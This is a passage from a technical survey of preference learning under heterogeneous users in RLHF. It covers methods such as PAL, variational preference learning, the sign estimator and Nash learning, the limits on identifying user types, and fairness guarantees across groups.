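PAL's main text experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and simulated users whose preferences depended on length. Most users preferred long summaries and a minority preferred short ones. After ten comparisons from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6 percent of their choices, compared with about 55 percent for an earlier method that treated new users alike. With 20 comparisons, it predicted new users' choices as well as those of users in the training data. The experiment shows that PAL can recover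 a division planted in the data, but this division was easy to recover. If a simulated user always follows length, a single comparison is enough to reveal their preference.

PAL's prototypes may not be types. Suppose two prototypes have length rewards of 2.2 and −2.2, and every user's weight on the first is between 30 and 70 percent. Prototypes of 0.88 and −0.88, with weights between 0 and 100 percent, could give every user exactly the same reward. So the data can identify each user's reward without identifying the prototypes. On a real dataset of choices between images, PAL with a single prototype beat the previous best model. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed much of the disagreement from datasets of this kind.

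Variational preference learning, introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), places users in the shared space without a fixed list of prototypes. According to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), a neural network converts several of a user's labelled comparisons into a mean and a variance in that space. The reward model then bases its predictions on a position drawn from that distribution. Because the variance measures uncertainty about the position, the system can choose questions that reduce it and place a new user with fewer comparisons. The method improved on earlier ones by 10 to 25 percent in three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks with planted conflicts between users. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement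 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar approach in which the language model itself, not only its reward, depends on the user's position.

In-context reward adaptation needs no separate fitting step for a new user. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, reads the person's earlier comparisons and predicts the next one. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tested this on choices between gambles on food by 42 real people. The accuracy for people the model hadn't seen in training depended on the number of example comparisons:

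| Example comparisons from the new person | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The researchers chose which participants to treat as a new type, so the experiment tests prediction rather than the discovery of groups. Response times helped even more in a simulation with unfamiliar reward functions, where they raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69 to 88 percent.

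Sun and colleagues prove that a network with one layer of linear attention cannot adapt to every new person from binary choices alone. The network averages the feature differences, each multiplied by 1 or −1 depending on the choice, and applies a fixed linear formula to the result. No such formula works for everyone because the average is a nonlinear function of the person's weights. They conclude more broadly that adapting to new people from binary choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but if the features vary in every direction, each set of weights gives a different average, so a nonlinear formula could recover the weights. This is consistent with the earlier result that enough varied comparisons identify one person's reward.

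Real datasets can barely supply the 10 to 20 comparisons per user that PAL requires. Using 20 to estimate a typical PRISM user's preferences would leave almost none for testing the predictions, and according to *EXACT* (2026), some PRISM users made only about ten. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which evaluates methods on both familiar and new annotators, had to choose between data with many people and data with many comparisons per person. After filtering, PRISM had 1,287 users with about six conversations each, while a dataset of Reddit summaries had 40 annotators with about 3,750 comparisons each.

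Researchers often rely on simulated users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) used three common benchmarks. Two construct preferences from different aspects of response quality, and the third combines existing reward models to imitate different users. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and found that language models were not yet a substitute for people. Success on these benchmarks is therefore limited evidence that a method will work for real users.

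### Looking for groups among real annotators

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) trained a model on 21 annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries. They learned a list of numbers to represent each annotator and used these lists to divide the annotators into two groups. A single reward model predicted 52.1 percent of choices correctly, while separate models for the two groups predicted 53.2 and 52.7 percent.

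All three figures are close to what guessing would give, and the paper doesn't compare the groups with random ones. The similarities between annotators are also weak evidence. With eight numbers per annotator, the strongest similarities that Shashidhar and colleagues list are 0.80 and −0.88, on a scale from −1 to 1. But 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and if their lists of numbers pointed in random directions, we would expect about one pair above 0.8 and another below −0.8. With 16 numbers per annotator, the strongest listed similarities are only 0.45 and −0.38, and they involve different pairs of people.

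The same dataset could support a much better test because each annotator made many comparisons. Researchers could randomly split each annotator's comparisons in half, cluster the annotators separately on each half, and check whether the same people end up together. They could also compare the gain in accuracy from clustering with the gain from many random groupings of the annotators. If the groups passed both checks, they would reflect lasting differences between annotators, though these could still be differences in care or consistency rather than in what people want.

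## What can be done when the types are not identified?

Some goals can be met without identifying the types. To predict how new annotators would split on a pair, a developer needs only the choice shares, which anonymous comparisons identify. Giving each type its own model, or protecting whichever type fares worst, requires identifying the types. Choosing the response with the highest average reward requires more than the choice shares but less than the full set of types.

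### Average reward

Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so that constant shouldn't affect which response a developer picks. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, a rule for combining the types' rewards meets this requirement only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. Weighting people equally gives the average reward, which still depends on measuring each person's reward in units of their own noise.

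Anonymous comparisons don't determine even this average in general. In the population where 60 percent prefer short answers and 40 percent prefer long ones, the short answer wins 58 percent of comparisons, and its average reward is 0.44 higher than the long answer's. If instead three-quarters of people pick the short answer 77 percent of the time and one-quarter pick it 1 percent of the time, it still wins 58 percent of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.24 lower than the long answer's, because the minority's preference is much stronger than the majority's.

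Shirali and colleagues' simplest proof takes any population, shrinks it to a fraction of its size, multiplies its rewards to compensate, and fills the gap with people who are indifferent:

| People who prefer short | Their reward difference | Average reward difference | Short wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 10% | 22 | 2.2 | 55% |
| 1% | 220 | 2.2 | 50.5% |

Suppose some method could rank the two answers better than chance, using an amount of data that depended only on the average rewards. It would have to work in every row of the table, but far enough down, its data look like coin tosses. The same is true of a table in which people prefer long answers. Given coin tosses, the method would therefore have to choose "short" more than half the time and "long" more than half the time, which is impossible.

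This is consistent with the earlier power series, which identifies the average weights when rewards are linear in continuously varying features, because that result uses pairs that barely differ. If the two answers differ in length by only a tenth as much, short wins 51.1 percent of the time in the first 58 percent population and 49.4 percent in the second, which gives the right sign for both averages. But if 1 percent of people care intensely, only pairs of almost identical length reveal the average, and their win rates are very close to 50 percent. No fixed amount of data is enough for every population, although a developer who can put an upper limit on how strongly anyone might feel can work out how much to collect.

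### Correcting the average with linked answers

Two comparisons by the same person allow a partial correction. Write D for one person's reward difference between two responses, m for its average across people and V for its variance. Standard DPO treats the share of people who prefer the first response as σ(m). Shirali and colleagues add the next term that doesn't vanish:

E[σ(D)] ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V.

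Anonymous data don't identify V, but linked answers give an approximation:

V ≈ [P(same person picks A twice) − P(A)²] / σ′(m)².

Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict joint answers and then give it the same pair twice as its input, so the two answers in the dataset can be about different pairs.

For example, suppose half the population has a reward difference of 1.2 in favour of short and the other half has 0.8 in favour of long, so the average is 0.2 in favour of short. A standard fit gives 0.16, and the corrected fit gives 0.20. But the correction ignores skew. If 60 percent of people have a difference of 1 in favour of short and 40 percent have 1 in favour of long, the average is again 0.2, but the standard fit gives 0.19 and the corrected fit overshoots to 0.23. The correction is therefore sensible when disagreement is roughly symmetric, but it can make the estimate worse when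 one group outnumbers the other.

With much richer data, the average reward can be recovered exactly. Suppose one person from each of K equally common types labels every pair, and we keep only the pairs on which they all agree. The probability that they all chose A over B is then σ(Km), where m is the average difference in reward between A and B, so training on these pairs with a loss based on that probability recovers it. In a test with three simulated types who preferred responses of different lengths, this method raised a DPO model's agreement with the true average ranking from 67.4 to 71.7 percent.

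Keeping only the unanimous pairs can discard most of the data. If four types split two against two, and each picks its preferred answer 90 percent of the time, only 1.6 percent of the pairs are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and converges to the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to fit a reward model for each type and average them, which uses all the data but requires knowing who belongs to which type.

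### What standard training finds instead

If a developer ignores the differences between people, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often each one wins against a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in 2023. The proof is short if the developer compares all pairs equally often and the reward can take any value for each response. At the best fit, every response i satisfies

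Σⱼ P(i ≻ j) = Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where j runs over the other responses. The left side is the response's total win rate. The right side is larger for responses with higher fitted rewards, so the two rankings must agree.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types judge three responses. The Borda count here includes each response's draw against itself, counted as half a win.

| Response | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Average reward | Borda count |
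|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.62 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0.55 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 |

B has the highest average reward, but standard training ranks A first. Both types like A more than C, so A beats C 86 percent of the time. B beats C only 63 percent of the time, because type 1 slightly prefers C, and type 2 can't choose B more than 100 percent of the time, despite its very strong preference for B. If C, which is neither type's favourite, weren't in the dataset, B would have both the highest average reward and the highest Borda count.

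The Borda ranking depends on which responses the developer samples, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them, and the top option in 136. In half of those 306 cases, shifting less than 23 percent of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

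*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same distortion in terms of people instead of responses. If feature differences follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights point in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. People who choose decisively therefore count for less. But how much they count falls only in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so their influence levels off as their preferences get stronger. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it says that the people who care most are ignored in the limit.

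### Following the majority

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator as a remedy. It uses only which response the majority prefers, not the size of the majority. It assumes that any deviation from the average rewards, taken across all responses at once, is as common as the opposite deviation. This symmetry holds for normally distributed tastes and for two equally common types, whatever their preferences, but never for two types of unequal size.

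If two responses have the same average reward, then under symmetry each person who leans towards the first is matched by someone who leans equally towards the second, so the pair splits 50/50. If we raise the first response's average reward, more people choose it. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher average reward. In the table above, B beats A 50.2 percent of the time, which is the correct order, but it would take about 225,000 comparisons of that pair for the lead to reach two standard errors.

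Aouad and colleagues use this fact by changing the training loss. Training with cross-entropy, the standard loss, fits the reward to the size of each share. They instead choose the reward that correctly predicts as many individual choices as possible, which amounts to agreeing with as many majorities as possible. With linear rewards and suitably varied features, this recovers the direction of the average weight vector but not its length. With n comparisons, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so in practice they use a smooth approximation.

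Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini answered for each one, using a summary of a real person's survey responses, and the researchers fitted a reward to those answers and treated it as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average weights was 41 degrees, down from 63 under standard training, and disagreement with the true average ranking fell from about 12 percent of pairs to 8 percent. The sign estimator also beat an EM method that used annotator IDs to fit two, three or five types. The simulated people weren't exactly symmetric, so the estimator tolerates some violation of the symmetry assumption, but an error of 41 degrees is still large.

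The sign estimator can rank answers wrongly when preferences are too asymmetric. In the population where a quarter of people pick the short answer only 1 percent of the time, 58 percent of choices favour the short answer but the average reward favours the long one, so the estimator would get the order wrong. The developer could not detect this error from anonymous data on that one pair. The method suits disagreements where people spread out evenly around a common view, but it is risky where a small group might be badly hurt.

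### Guarantees for any population

A developer who doesn't trust the symmetry assumption can ask how bad the result could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that the method chooses, in the worst possible population. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and let c be the reward difference that corresponds to a utility difference of 1. They then prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

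(c/2)(1 + e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−c))

when there are many responses, even with unlimited data. If c is 2.2, this is 1.37, so a developer can be sure of only 73 percent of the best average utility. If c is 10, the figure drops to 20 percent.

The proof considers one good response among many ordinary ones. Suppose c = 5, and 2.5 percent of people have a utility of 1 for the good response and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has a utility of 0.01 for each ordinary response and 0 for the good one. People split 50/50 on every pair of responses, because the large group's slight preference balances the small group's strong one. The good response has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but it can't be identified from the shares.

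Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture of responses, that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. In the table of three responses it would choose B, which beats both A and C. The guarantee follows from drawing a straight line above the logistic curve. If U is the average utility of one policy and U* that of another, the first policy's win rate against the second is at most

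½ + c(U/4 − ℓU*), where ℓ = (σ(c) − ½)/c.

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, so U/4 is at least ℓU*. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound.

Standard RLHF and DPO do worse. Their distortion is at least about twice as high for large c when the policy can choose any response, and it can grow exponentially in c when the policy must stay close to the original model. This growth can occur because the fitted reward is most accurate for the pairs that annotators compared most often, but the constrained policy may have to choose between responses that annotators rarely compared.

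Nash learning doesn't guarantee any particular person a good outcome, because a policy can have a high average utility and still give a minority nothing. The guarantee on average utility is a worst-case lower bound, so it doesn't imply that Nash learning will beat RLHF in a typical population. It also assumes that everyone's utilities fit on the same scale from 0 to 1.

### Bounds on group sizes

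Sometimes the identified set is narrow enough to act on directly. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favourite response and ask how large each group could be. They assume that people answer without noise. Everyone whose favourite is response i then picks i against any alternative, so the group's share can't exceed i's lowest win rate:

wᵢ ≤ uᵢ, where uᵢ is the minimum over j of P(i ≻ j).

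The two populations described earlier rank short, medium and long answers differently but split 50/50 on every pair. Medium is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. The bound implies that each length is the favourite of at most 50 percent of people, and in this case no tighter bound is possible.

Kim and colleagues then choose each response with probability proportional to its upper bound, which here means showing each length a third of the time. A group that makes up half the population gets its favourite a third of the time, or two-thirds of its proportional share. In general, every group gets at least 1/(u₁ + … + u_M) of its share, a figure the developer can calculate from the data. No method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee more than 2/M of a group's share in every population with M responses, so two-thirds is the best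 possible guarantee for three responses. Under this rule, a group with share w also can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

However, the proportional policy often shows people less popular responses. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, its choice beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. But the proportional policy gave every group at least 49 percent of its proportional share on average, while RLHF always chose a single film. An adjustable version lets a developer choose a policy between these two.

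The formula relies heavily on the assumption that people answer without noise. If everyone prefers short answers but picks them only 90 percent of the time, the formula gives an upper bound of 90 percent on the share of people who prefer short answers, which leaves room for a group of 10 percent that doesn't exist. Proportionality also applies only to favourites, so giving a group its close second choice doesn't count.

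### Ensembles that match the shares

Instead of choosing one policy, a developer could keep several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted set of reward functions as pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the reward functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The developer can train a model on each reward function, then show users answers from several models, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random.

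A small set of reward functions is enough for approximate calibration. If we drew k annotators at random and used their true reward functions, the expected squared error on each pair would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 annotators. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of roughly this size always exists, and that removing reward functions far from mainstream opinion needn't harm calibration much. But we don't observe anyone's reward function, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known shares. Their practical method adds one reward model at a time, training each on the errors left by the previous ones.

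On four datasets with several labels per pair, sets of two to four models had lower calibration error on new prompts than any single reward that picks one response in each pair with certainty. Such a reward is a weak baseline because it has to predict 0 or 100 percent even when 58 percent of people prefer the shorter response, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 58 percent. One of the datasets used scores from other models in place of human labels. The method needs several annotators per pair, which many preference datasets lack, but it doesn't require their identities.

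Calibration guarantees only that the shares on each pair are correct. For example, a set could contain two equally weighted reward functions, one ranking answers short, medium, long and the other ranking them in reverse. This set is perfectly calibrated for both of the populations that split 50/50 on every pair. A developer who offered users one model for each reward function would serve the first population well, but half of the second wants medium answers, which neither model would provide. The reward functions in a calibrated set are possible viewpoints, and treating them as groups discovered in the population would be a mistake.

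### Protecting the worst-off group

Some methods maximise the reward of the worst-off group. This goal needs more information than any of the others, because a group of any size can determine the result. For example, a 58 percent share for the short answer doesn't even show whether anyone wants long answers.

Even a developer who knows the groups has to choose a common zero for their rewards, for example by measuring how much each group gains over the original model. Otherwise, adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off, which is why Shirali and colleagues' result about weighted sums rules out the minimum.

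Kim and colleagues note that these methods generally assume the developer has labels for the groups. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead infers the groups with EM and then maximises the utility of the worst-off group. If the data don't determine the types, EM may infer the wrong groups, and the method may then protect a group that doesn't exist and neglect a real one.

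When a developer can observe relevant facts about users, groups defined in advance are a safer choice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every predefined group, even if the groups overlap. Each person makes only one comparison, but the developer must know their group memberships both in training and in use. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Each group's benchmark is the best fixed policy for that group, so the guarantee covers every group, not only the one that fares worst.

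In a test on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so much of the improvement over Nash learning came from not favouring the majority's choice. The guarantee becomes much stronger when a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is free to choose. But age and expertise may be only weakly related to what people want, and if a group's members disagree, its guarantee can be as weak as the one for the whole population.
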